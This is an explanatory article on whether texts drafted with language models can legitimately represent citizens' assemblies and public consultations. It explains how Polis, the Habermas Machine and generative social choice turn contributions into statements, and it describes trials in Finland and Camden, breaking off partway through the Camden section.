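# Legitimacy of AI-drafted texts in citizens' assemblies and public consultations

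## Who writes the text, and what makes it legitimate

Citizens' assemblies and public consultations are two ways for a public authority to ask people what they want. Both end in a written text, which may be a list of recommendations, a summary of comments, or a short statement that a group can accept. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some organisers and officials have used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to sort and summarise what people contribute, and sometimes to write the draft. Here, an AI-drafted text is one that someone presents as a group's position or views and whose wording or structure comes at least partly from a language model. Whether anyone should treat such a text as the group's own is a question about its legitimacy.

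### Two ways of asking the public

A citizens' assembly is a group that organisers pick by lot to reflect a population. Its members learn about an issue, discuss it with the help of facilitators and make recommendations. National assemblies on climate policy generally have 100 to 150 members, according to *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from CAST, a British research centre on climate and society. The authority or funder behind an assembly often fixes its topic and way of working in advance. The lottery usually has two stages. According to the OECD's 2022 guidelines on participation, the authority first sends between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations to a random sample. It then draws a smaller group from the people who accept, matching the population on traits such as age, gender and location.

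A public consultation is an open call by a public body for comments on a proposal. Anyone may respond, and respondents mostly write alone and never meet. The OECD notes that they tend to be older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban, so their responses are a poor guide to how many people hold a view. The responses are more useful for learning which views and reasons exist and for finding practical problems that officials have missed. The OECD therefore suggests consultation for feedback on a draft plan or for technical advice, and a group picked by lot for informed recommendations or for common ground on a contentious issue.

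Assembly members can vote at the end on what goes out in their name, and this is the difference that matters most for who owns the text. DemocracyNext's *During the assembly*, a guide from an organisation that promotes assemblies, sets the threshold for each recommendation at 75 to 80% support and always gives members the final say over the wording. This is ratification, the step in which participants amend, approve or reject a draft before it counts as theirs.

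Respondents to a consultation rarely vote on the text that summarises their comments. Someone else writes the summary, and respondents usually see it only when the government publishes it. Under the UK Government's *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018), departments should state how many responses they received and explain how these informed the policy, and should do so within 12 weeks or give a reason for the delay. Governments often publish the summary together with their response to it, as in the UK Government's *Summary of responses and government response* (2022), which followed a 12-week consultation on a draft statement of environmental principles. An assembly member who notices that the draft omits a point can object before the vote, but a consultation respondent who notices an omission can usually complain only after publication.

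### Where the writing happens, and where AI can enter

Before anyone drafts the final text, someone has written the question, the briefing papers, the notes of each discussion and a list of themes drawn from those notes. Each of these texts narrows what the next writer has to work with. AI has eleven plausible uses in an assembly. Translation applies at every stage, while the other ten apply to particular texts. Consultations share several of these uses and add another, drafting the official reply.

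| Text | Who has usually written it | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Question and agenda | The commissioning authority and the organisers | Cluster suggestions from the wider public |
| Briefing | Organisers and experts | Simplify and summarise the material; suggest questions for speakers; answer members' questions when no expert is in the room |
| Notes of discussions | Facilitators and note-takers | Facilitate small groups; measure the quality of the discussion as it happens |
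| Themes | Facilitators; in a consultation, officials or contractors | Combine the output of many groups, or of thousands of comments |
| Draft recommendations | Members, with facilitators, experts and sometimes lawyers | Propose group statements; play devil's advocate against an emerging agreement |
| Final report | Members, with an outside operator or a secretariat | Produce versions for different audiences |
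| Official reply | The authority | Draft an answer to each theme |

These uses carry very different risks. When an AI plays devil's advocate by asking members open questions, the members still write the text themselves. But if it combines their notes into themes or proposes a statement for them to accept, its output goes straight into the result. Facilitators who combine notes by hand can work on a whiteboard while members watch and object. Members will find a language model's sorting much harder to follow, so organisers who use one need to bring the output back to them for correction. Organisers of an assembly in Deschutes County, Oregon, have tried AI tools on the record of members' discussions.

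*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) groups the text-producing uses of AI (translating, synthesising and helping people to formulate what they mean) as "literary technologies". Reber, a philosopher at the French national research centre CNRS, adds that researchers know far better how to judge a translation than a synthesis of a political debate that is supposed to reflect every opinion. Yet a synthesis is what assemblies and consultations most want from the software.

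A summary also depends on what was recorded. The French company Make.org built Panoramic, a tool that lets the public ask questions about the record of France's convention on the end of life, an assembly of 185 people that considered assisted dying. David Mas of Make.org told Democracy Technologies that a search engine finds some 30 to 50 relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. In the same interview, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who sat on the convention's governance committee, objected that the tool mostly repeated the experts. The organisers had filmed the plenary sessions, where experts spoke, but as far as Landemore could tell, they had not recorded the small groups in which citizens talked to one another. A better model would not have helped, because the citizens' arguments were missing from its material. Recording everyone would not be simple either,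 because, as Mas pointed out, people in working groups usually do not want to be quoted and full transcripts are hard to anonymise.

### Who did the writing before AI

The realistic comparison for an AI draft is with the work of the professionals who already write for assemblies and consultations, rather than with a text that citizens wrote themselves from a blank page. Some assemblies do come close to having citizens write the whole text. According to DemocracyNext, members write the final recommendations in their own words in most cases. Even then, DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* gives the job of preparing the final report to the outside operator that runs the event, or to a permanent secretariat where the authority has one. In consultations, civil servants or a research firm they hire write the whole summary.

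The French Citizens' Convention for Climate shows how large their part can be. President Macron announced it in 2019 in response to the Yellow Vest protests, which began partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. The convention's 150 members, picked by lot, were asked to find socially fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. Macron promised to pass their measures on "without filter" to a referendum, parliament or the government. In return, he wanted proposals ready to become law, which few people picked by lot know how to write.

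A team of thirty researchers observed the convention. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle that repeated over several months. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the citizens' proposals, technical advisers assessed them and legal advisers rewrote them in legal terms. At the next session, the citizens adjusted the reworked version. After the sixth session, any member could suggest amendments, which went to a vote if they had at least 20 supporters. The final report was 460 pages long.

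The lawyers described their work in the Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Méthodologie suivie par le comité légistique pour réaliser la transcription juridique* (2020). It lists ten people, including a member of the Conseil d'État (France's highest administrative court), a lecturer in public law and the head of the carbon markets office at the environment ministry. They divided the measures among themselves, wrote a sheet for each measure or group of measures, and reviewed every sheet together. They worked from the documents of the sixth session and the summaries of its debates. When a proposal lacked detail, they had to be "imaginative" about its scope or how to carry it out, and they sometimes offered several options. In some cases they kept the citizens' aim but dropped wording that could not fit into existing law. In others they proposed variants that were more likely to be adopted.

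Outsiders chose the words, filled the gaps and leaned towards what the government might accept, which would sound alarming in a description of an AI system. But the lawyers worked under limits that should also apply to any substitute. They had a written mandate and gave no opinion on the merits of a measure. They left missing rates and dates in square brackets, struck through the legal text they wanted to delete and printed their additions in purple. Most sheets explained the reasoning behind the draft, or the reasons for not offering one. A citizen who disliked a clause could see where it departed from current law and knew whom to ask. This partly achieves traceability, the ability to follow each claim in a text back to the contributions it rests on.

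Giraudet and colleagues saw some experts push for certain measures or discard others, and facilitators intervened only some of the time. In their survey at the seventh session, when the convention voted on its measures, members were more than twice as likely to say that the legal and technical advisers had clarified the citizens' intentions as to say that they had proposed measures nobody had thought of. Only 63 members answered, so this is suggestive at best. The researchers nonetheless conclude that the citizens kept full responsibility for the result, partly because they had resisted the organisers on other matters, for example by getting the carbon tax removed from the agenda.

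The final vote supports that conclusion less strongly than its high approval rates suggest. Members voted on 44 blocks of up to 13 measures each and approved all but one, most with at least 85% approval. They had learned the voting rules a few hours earlier, and many protested that they wanted to vote measure by measure. The researchers think the blocks raised approval, because members could not reject one measure without rejecting the others in its block. Each member had also helped draw up only about a fifth of the measures and relied on other groups and their drafters for the rest.

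The convention also ran a small consultation of its own, which sets a low human baseline for comparison with AI. Its website collected about 3,400 contributions from the general public, which the organisers had summarised between sessions. The citizens, who already had more information than they could handle, made almost no use of the summaries.

### Legitimate in principle, and legitimate in people's eyes

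Whether the lawyers' role made the French text less legitimate depends on what "legitimate" means. Procedural legitimacy depends on how people made a text, whatever its content. The criteria are whether participants had an equal say and exchanged reasons, whether the process was open, and whether someone answers for the result. Perceived legitimacy is whether people in fact regard a process or its result as fair and acceptable. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, makes much the same distinction between normative theories, which set criteria that a political system ought to meet, and empirical theories, which study what citizens believe about it.

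Perceived legitimacy can differ from actual legitimacy. On general political questions, the French convention's members resembled the wider population fairly well, though they cared more about the environment. Yet in a public survey by Giraudet and colleagues in autumn 2020, 74% of the respondents who had heard of the convention doubted that its members were representative. The same survey found more than 65% support for every measure the convention had considered putting to a referendum. People can distrust a process and like its results, and presumably the reverse also happens. An opinion poll in which people say they would accept an AI-drafted summary is therefore evidence only about perceived legitimacy.

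Political scientists also sort legitimacy by its source. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) distinguishes input legitimacy ("government by the people"), which a decision has when it responds to what the governed want, from output legitimacy ("government for the people"), which it has when it solves their problems. In the French case, the members kept a 28-hour working week out of the final list by refusing to endorse it, which is an example of input legitimacy. Whether the remaining measures would reach the 40% target is a matter of output legitimacy. The members had only rough estimates of each measure's effect, which arrived days before the vote, and no estimate for the whole package.

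Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the process between input and output. Schmidt's earlier article, *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, describes it as governing "with the people" and gives five criteria: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. These criteria can conflict. From the sixth session onwards, the French organisers gave up some transparency by keeping the drafting confidential to shield the citizens from outside pressure. Procedural legitimacy, as defined above, covers input and throughput but not output.

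Schmidt also argues that extensive citizen input may legitimate a policy that works badly, and good results may make up for limited participation, but excellent procedure cannot make up for poor results or limited participation. Bad procedure can discredit both the input and the results. Schmidt's example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 amid charges of nepotism and abusive contracting that overshadowed its achievements. If this applies to AI drafting, a well-documented AI summary will not legitimate a consultation that the affected people never heard about, and a summary that nobody can check may discredit a consultation even if many of them responded.

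Scharpf and Schmidt's account may not fully apply here, because they were writing about institutions that can bind people, and most assemblies and consultations only advise. The French convention was also advisory, despite the political rhetoric, as a post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog points out. Macron later remarked that the citizens' text was not "the Bible or the Koran". But an advisory text has little force of its own, so its influence depends largely on readers accepting it as a fair account of what the group wants. Scharpf also argues that the need for justification grows with the interests at stake. By that reasoning, a summary of comments on a cycle path needs less justification than a recommendation on assisted dying.

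People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about what an AI-drafted text needs in order to count as a group's own. Some say that if participants can amend, approve or reject the draft, their approval makes it theirs, whoever or whatever wrote it. Others answer that finding the words is part of deliberating, so a group that receives them ready-made has skipped some of the work that would have made the text its own. A third view, which fits consultations best and draws on the legal duty to consider responses, is that legitimacy depends mainly on officials, who must read what people sent and answer for what they do with it.

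## How software turns many contributions into one text

Software can turn many people's contributions into a group's text in several ways, some of which hardly involve a language model. Polis, an online platform dating from 2012, asks people to vote on one another's short comments and uses statistics to find the ones that opposing camps agree on. The Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind, writes a single statement for a small group after predicting which draft its members would choose. Generative social choice, a method from researchers at Harvard and Cornell, produces a short list of statements so that people who disagree can each find one close to their own view. All three use some form of voting, whereas theme extraction, which the UK government's Consult tool performs on consultation responses, only sorts what people wrote.

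### Clustering votes: Polis

An organiser starts a Polis conversation by posing a question and writing some opening comments. Participants see one comment at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit comments of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to one another. The platform became well known after Taiwan used it in a consultation on how to regulate Uber.

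The votes form a table with one row per participant and one column per comment. An agree vote counts as 1 and a disagree vote as −1. Most cells stay empty because few people vote on every comment. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 conversations, which typically had about 330 participants, 130 comments and 33 votes per participant. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that comment (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026, *The Structure of Bridging*).

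With 130 comments, each participant is a point in a space of 130 dimensions. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, reduces these to two so that the participants can be plotted on a map. It finds the direction along which their votes differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference. If people who want more cycle lanes mostly want fewer parking spaces too, their votes on both subjects will move them in the same direction. People who vote alike therefore tend to be close together on the map.

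Polis then uses the k-means algorithm to sort the people on the map into groups. The algorithm places k centre points, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis tries values of k from two to at most five and picks one. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) notes that k-means minimises participants' total distance from their centres, and questions whether this is a sound goal for making sense of a debate. A few people with unusual votes add little to the total, so the algorithm can leave them inside a larger group. Computer scientists have developed "fair clustering" methods with other goals, including fair representation.

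The number of groups also depends on Polis's earlier calculations, because Polis recalculates the groups as votes arrive and starts each time from the last result. Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch for 112 conversations and got the same number of groups as Polis had reported in only 70. In 33 of the other 42, the new calculation gave more groups. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are better, but a report that "the public fell into two camps" may partly reflect the order in which people voted.

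Once it has groups, Polis scores each comment by how well it does in all of them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the non-profit behind Polis, gives the formula. For each group, the software calculates

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted, and they matter less as votes come in. A pass is a vote without an agree, so it lowers the score as much as a disagree does.

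Suppose 100 people have voted on three comments, and Polis has sorted them into a group of 80 and a group of 20.

| Comment | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Agree overall | Lower of the two rates | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 (95%) | 2 (10%) | 78% | 10% | 77/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |
| B | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70% | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |
| C | 50 (62.5%) | 20 (100%) | 70% | 62.5% | 51/82 × 21/22 ≈ 0.59 |

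A plain count of supporters puts A first. Polis puts A last because nearly everyone in the small group rejects it. The Computational Democracy Project deliberately designed the score to counter the "tyranny of the majority", and says that one small group united against a comment can keep it from scoring well. But Polis also ranks C above B, even though they have the same number of supporters and B has equal support in both groups. Remesh, a rival platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a comment by its approval rate in the group that likes it least, which puts B first.

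Blair and colleagues explain why the two platforms differ. For a fixed number of supporters, multiplying favours comments with equal numbers of supporters in each group, while taking the minimum favours comments supported by an equal share of each group. If a comment has 60 supporters across groups of 70 and 30 people, the product is highest when 30 come from each group, and the minimum is highest when 42 come from the larger group and 18 from the smaller, which is 60% of each.

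Each of the three comments therefore wins under a different reasonable rule. Someone who thinks every participant should count equally will defend the plain count, while someone who worries about permanent minorities will prefer one of the other rules. How much extra weight a small group's objection deserves is a political choice that statistics cannot settle. Polis's developers made that choice for every organiser who uses the standard score.

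The score also changes if the software draws the groups differently. Suppose it had split the group of 80 into two groups of 40, with B's 56 supporters in that group divided evenly and C's 50 divided into 40 and 10. B would then score about 0.33 and C about 0.24, so B would overtake C without anyone changing a vote. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the score can vary considerably with the choice of groups. Blair and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on a single set of groups. It takes each of the other comments in turn, splits participants into those who agreed with that comment and those who did not, and checks how the comment being scored does on both sides. It then averages the results. In their tests, this gave more stable rankings than Polis's score when votes were missing.

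The software first selects which comments people see. Gelauff worked out the rule from Polis's source code. It gives priority to new comments, comments that separate the groups, and comments that people agree with. If everyone has agreed with one comment and everyone has disagreed with another, the first gets 121 times the priority of the second after ten votes each, and 961 times after thirty, other things being equal. A comment that meets early opposition may hardly appear again, even if later participants would have liked it. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug made Polis show all comments with equal probability, so the same debate could have produced a different record depending on when it took place.

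Polis produces a map of groups and a ranked list of comments in participants' own words, and someone still has to turn these into a report. Its developers have considered using language models for this. If a model writes the report, the wording will be the model's, but much of the structure will probably come from the groups and rankings.

### Writing one statement: the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in October 2024, describe it as a "caucus mediator", meaning that it deals with each participant privately and then makes a proposal to the group. Participants never speak to one another. Groups usually had five members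 and spent about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure went as follows:

1. Each participant privately wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model read all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model predicted how each participant would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The software ran an election with the predicted rankings and kept the winner. It repeated steps 2 to 4 to obtain several winners, normally four.
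5. The participants ranked these themselves, and the same voting rule picked one.
6. Participants wrote critiques of that statement. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write revised statements, which it selected in the same way.
7. Participants ranked the revised statements and then chose between the first winner and the revised one.

People therefore voted on four of the 64 statements in each round, and the system used predicted votes to eliminate the other 60. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that this simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the result. In the trials, UK participants preferred the machine's statements to those of non-professional human mediators 56% of the time.

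The two models learned from earlier rounds of the same exercise. The researchers trained the writing model on group statements that participants had rated as high quality. For the predicting model, they broke participants' rankings into pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. It gives each statement a score r for each person, and the probability that the person prefers statement s to statement t is

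e^r(s) / (e^r(s) + e^r(t)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. In 2024, the small model trained this way predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model.

If the model misjudges somebody, that person's simulated vote goes to the wrong statement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that such errors may affect some people more than others, such as those who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

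Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Suppose a council is considering closing a street to cars, and five people rank four drafts. Three drafts (W1, W2 and W3) say in nearly the same words that the street should close at weekends. The fourth (K) says it should stay open.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One person | W1, W2, W3, K |
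| One person | W2, W1, W3, K |
| One person | W3, W1, W2, K |
| Two people | K, W1, W2, W3 |

If only first choices counted, K would win with two votes, although three of the five people rank it last. In head-to-head comparisons, W1 beats K by 3 to 2 and each of the other weekend drafts by 4 to 1, so W1 wins. Near-copies of a statement do not split its vote under this method, a property theorists call independence of clones. This is useful because a language model that answers the same request 16 times may well produce near-copies. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the researchers also chose the method because it resists strategic voting.

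Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose nine people rank statements X, Y and Z. Four rank them X, Y, Z; three rank them Y, Z, X; and two rank them Z, X, Y. X then beats Y by 6 to 3, Y beats Z by 7 to 2, and Z beats X by 5 to 4, so each statement loses to one of the others. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its weakest victory. The chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 6, the smaller of 6 and 7, while Z's direct win over X has a strength of 5. X also comes out ahead of Y, by 6 to 5, because the only chain from Y back to X includes Z's 5 to 4 win over X. X therefore wins.

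A minority may still detest a statement that wins this way. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that the Schulze method is better suited to majority decisions than to finding common ground. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the method treats them much like a single option, and the insulting one wins if even a slight majority prefers it. Minority opinions did influence the winning statements in the machine's trials, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this finding is an average and guarantees nothing to any particular group.

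Their alternative gives every set of voters a veto in proportion to its size, an idea that goes back to Moulin in 1981. A coalition of t of the n voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of other statements to it, and that set makes up more than 1 − t/n of all the candidates. With five voters and 16 candidates, one person can block any statement that they rank below at least 13 others, and two people can block any statement that they both rank below the same 10 others. A single offended member of a five-person group could block the insult, since that member prefers all 99 neutral statements.

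However, such a veto depends on the mix of candidate statements. If the model rarely writes anything the minority likes, the minority's members will struggle to find enough statements that they all prefer. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the source of the candidate statements broadly acceptable.

The writing model can also introduce new ideas. In a session on compulsory voting that *habermas machine* describes, the first winning statement proposed that the government should invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, which none of the participants had suggested. A human mediator might have done the same, and the participants could criticise the proposal in the next step. But a reader who saw only the final text could not tell which parts came from the group.

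The original trials involved groups far smaller than a citizens' assembly. Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2026 that organisers could work in layers. A thousand people would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and a model would write a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every layer, which they could not do if a model processed all thousand opinions at once. The researchers had not yet tested the idea at that scale.

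### Choosing several statements: generative social choice

A single statement may hide disagreement. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) set out to produce a "slate" of several statements instead, each expressing a whole point of view, with a mathematical guarantee that no sizeable group is ignored. Social choice, the mathematical study of voting, traditionally deals with a fixed list of options, such as candidates, but here the options include every relevant statement that anyone could write.

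Suppose there are n people and room for k statements. Write uᵢ(α) for how well statement α captures the view of person i. The method matches each person i to one statement on the slate, written ω(i), and every statement gets an equal number of people, give or take one. The slate satisfies "balanced justified representation" if there is some way of doing this matching so that no group of people S, possible statement α and threshold θ meet all three of these conditions:

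- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

A group is large enough to deserve a statement if it contains at least 1/k of the participants, where k is the number of statements in the slate. If all its members would rate some statement at a given level or higher, at least one of them must be matched to a statement they rate at that level or higher. With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members. If 20 people would all rate the same statement at least 5 on a scale from 0 to 6, but all rate the statements they are matched to 4 or lower, that matching fails. The slate fails if every possible matching fails because of some such group.

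This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Once one of the 20 gets a statement worth 5, the group has no complaint, even if the other 19 are unhappy. A group of 15 has no claim on a slate of five, but it would have one on a slate of seven, because the required size falls to just over 14.

It also matters that each statement represents an equal number of people. A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), gives the example of a slate with one statement for an opinion and one against it. Without this requirement, the slate could pass even if one side were much larger than the other, which would mislead readers. The follow-up extends the guarantee to statements of different lengths, so that the space an opinion takes up reflects how many people hold it.

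To build a slate of five statements for 100 people, the software first looks for the statement with the highest rating from the least satisfied of its 20 strongest supporters. It adds that statement to the slate, removes those 20 people, and repeats the search with the other 80. After five rounds, everyone has a statement. Fish and colleagues prove that the slate always meets the guarantee if the software can perfectly predict how much any person would like any statement and can always find the best statement for a set of people.

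Language models only approximate both. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict ratings, and it was off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The model was good at writing a statement for a group of people who could agree on one, but worse at finding such groups. The researchers therefore used clustering to find them, so much of the result again depends on how an algorithm sorts people.

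In a pilot, the researchers collected the views of 100 US residents on abortion and condensed them into five statements. They then matched each person in a new sample of 100 with one statement, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person gave a rating below "well". These ratings are high for such a divisive subject. But because the raters were new, the test showed that the five statements represented opinions in a similar sample, not whether the original participants recognised their own views in them.

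In the Polis example, with its groups of 80 and 20, a consensus text needs wording that both groups can accept, perhaps along the lines of comment B. A slate of five, by contrast, must include a statement that represents the small group if its members agree among themselves, and that statement may contradict the others. A council would learn more from the consensus text about what it can do without provoking either group, and more from the slate about how opinion divides. Tessler and colleagues note, however, that a group statement can also describe a range of opinions. If Fish and colleagues' procedure had to produce only one statement, it would look for the one that leaves the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible.

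### What the designer has to choose

All of these systems need an objective, and different objectives can lead to different texts from the same opinions. Suppose five people would rate one draft 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and another draft 4 each. A utilitarian rule adds up the ratings and selects the first draft, by 25 to 20. A rule named after the philosopher John Rawls considers only the lowest rating and selects the second. Experiments with an earlier version of the Habermas Machine used rules between these two extremes. According to Tessler and colleagues in 2026, adding up ratings lets participants gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a draft. Rankings avoid this because they don't record how strongly people feel. In this example, four of the five people would rank the first draft higher.

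The voting rule is a separate component of the Habermas Machine, so designers can replace it without retraining either model, for instance with a rule that gives minorities more weight. Organisers can publish the rule, and anyone with the rankings can check the count.

The effect of changing the prompt, the written instructions to a language model, is harder to predict. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarise each person's answers before it wrote any statements, partly to reduce bias from people's writing styles. In Chooi and colleagues' simulations, language models asked to write common-ground statements generally did well, but did noticeably worse when the researchers had not tuned them to the population. Training raises the same issue. The Habermas Machine's designers did nothing to make its 16 candidate statements diverse except prevent exact duplicates, and no voting rule can select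 a view that none of the candidates expresses.

Someone also has to decide how many groups or statements there should be. Polis allows at most five groups, and it found only two in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a reported number. A summary built on two groups will tend to describe a debate with two sides. Fish and colleagues treat the number of statements as fixed in advance, but suggest that organisers with some leeway could produce slates of several sizes and keep the one that fits best.

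Organisers make further choices before the software has any votes to analyse. In the 119 conversations Gelauff studied, they typically wrote 23 opening comments. Participants disagreed with these in 29% of votes, compared with 17% for comments by other participants. About half of the organisers required new comments to be approved before they appeared, and Polis does not tell participants whether their comments were approved. Gelauff recommends that organisers clean and analyse the votes again after a conversation closes, and publicly state what they prioritised.

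## What happened when assemblies and local panels used AI

Organisers of real assemblies have mostly used AI in the stages before the final text and left the final writing to people. Researchers in Finland went furthest, using ChatGPT to condense an assembly's facts and sort its recommendations before the members edited them. In London, Camden Council joined a trial of several AI tools but had stopped using most of them by the time its residents drafted their conclusions. In Oregon, organisers showed assembly members AI summaries of their own discussions but published only what the members had written.

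| Case | People | Where organisers used AI | Who settled the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, household energy, early 2025 | 54 | Briefing, questions for experts, list of facts, sorting of recommendations | Members edited it and voted |
| Camden, social care, September 2025 to March 2026 | Over 1,200 online; a panel of 41, of whom 30 returned | Predicted votes (unused), analysis of panel discussions (checked by hand), a question-answering assistant (hardly used) | The panel drafted, revised and voted |
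| Deschutes County, Oregon, youth homelessness, 2024 | 30 | Summaries of earlier discussions | Members wrote it and voted |
| MIT, campus sustainability, January 2025 | 19 students | Analysis of transcripts after the event | Students wrote it and voted |

### Finland: condensing questions and facts

Researchers from the University of Turku and the Finnish Environment Institute ran the Finnish assembly while two ministries were preparing energy and climate plans. According to the University of Turku's *Citizens' Assembly on Energy*, the researchers invited 8,000 randomly selected Finns, of whom almost 200 volunteered and 54 took part. The members met on six days, two on Zoom and four at a Helsinki hotel. They had to write a two-part statement that listed key facts about Finland's energy system and recommended how the state should steer households' energy use.

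Jäske, Kulha and colleagues wanted to find the best division of labour between participants, facilitators and AI (*Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, conference abstract). The results are in a Finnish-language report, Jäske, Leino and colleagues' *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* (2025). The team chose ChatGPT 4o Teams because it was cheap, met their data-protection requirements and was simple enough for moderators to use during a meeting. Setälä and Jäske told participants in their opening slides, *Flaire kansalaiskokous orientaatio* (2025), that AI would summarise the participants' statement and their questions for experts, and that participants would have the final say on the statement.

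Participants did not always have the final say on the questions. In the first session, small groups wrote as many questions as they liked, and ChatGPT turned the combined list into nine. In the second session, the groups wrote and chose their questions without AI. In the third, ChatGPT again wrote nine questions from everyone's drafts on energy poverty. On energy advice, each moderator used ChatGPT to reduce their group's questions to two. The groups could not edit these two questions, but they could decide which to ask and which to hold in reserve.

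Participants and moderators rated the questions after each session on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Average rating | Session 1 (AI) | Session 2 (participants) | Session 3 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, participants' view | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Usefulness, moderators' view | 7.8 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Variety, participants' view | 7.0 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Variety, moderators' view | 7.9 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

Participants found the first AI-written set of questions more useful than their own, so we can't simply conclude that people write better questions than ChatGPT. The topics also changed between sessions. Jäske and colleagues suggest that broad, descriptive questions suited an introduction to the energy system, but that by the third session participants wanted specifics. Participants may also have found the later AI questions more disappointing because they had written their own in between.

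The content of the questions is better evidence than the ratings. The organisers noticed that the first AI-written set left out questions that challenged the experts' main message, such as whether Finland has to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. ChatGPT had also dropped questions beginning with "why". Participants still gave this set their highest marks for usefulness, so the ratings were a poor guide to whether the summary was complete. In the third session, the model gave almost every group the same questions on energy advice, and participants complained that they were "too general" and "kind". The experts had felt more pressure in the second session, when participants wrote the questions themselves.

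Participants could change whatever ChatGPT produced for the statement. The organisers used ChatGPT to condense 27 draft facts into at most ten and to sort more than 120 draft recommendations under headings. Moderators thought the sorting worked well because it made duplicates easier to find and merge, but they wanted people to check it for lost details.

The condensed facts caused more difficulty. Groups edited them on Zoom, where each moderator had to lead the discussion, take notes in a shared spreadsheet and sometimes share a screen, all at once. At the end of that day, the moderators gave the facts 3.6 out of 10 for readiness. One reported that members had found inaccuracies and faulty logic in other groups' versions and thought the facts needed another round of correction. The organisers concluded they had not allowed enough time for editing.

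Participants chose eight facts by vote, and the organisers had them checked. The University of Turku's *Tervetuloa energia-aiheiseen kansalaiskokoukseen!* (2025), the slides for the last day, lists two proposed corrections. One fact put households and farms at 24% of electricity use when the figure was 30%. Another described Finland as dependent on imported electricity, although the country roughly covers its own needs over a whole year. Jäske and colleagues count only one of these corrections as necessary. It is unclear whether the model or the participants introduced the errors.

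On the last day, members voted on the recommendations one by one on paper and chose 22. After a language edit, they approved the whole statement unanimously by a show of hands. In a survey that day, they rated the final recommendations 6.4 out of 10 for usefulness on average, but individual ratings varied widely. Some members evidently approved a text that they thought was only partly useful.

Participants' average overall rating of the AI, on a scale from harmful (0) to useful (10), fell from 6.9 to 5.8 after the third session and then recovered to 6.7. Moderators' ratings fell much further, from 8.2 to 3.6, and then rose to 6.1. At the end, both groups were about evenly balanced on whether assemblies should use AI more or less. One moderator wondered whether people would write less carefully if they thought of their writing as raw material for a machine, but no participant had said so.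 Jäske and colleagues recommend that organisers always return AI output to the people whose material went into it, so that they can restore radical ideas, minority views and critical questions.

### Camden: planned tools that the council set aside

Camden, a London borough, was the first place to try Waves, a consultation method that alternates between open online rounds and a small panel. Demos, a British think tank, leads the €1 million trial with funding from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Camden used Waves to ask residents about adult social care, which supports adults who need help because of age, illness or disability. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) reports on the process. The delivery budget was £31,500, excluding staff costs and the evaluation.

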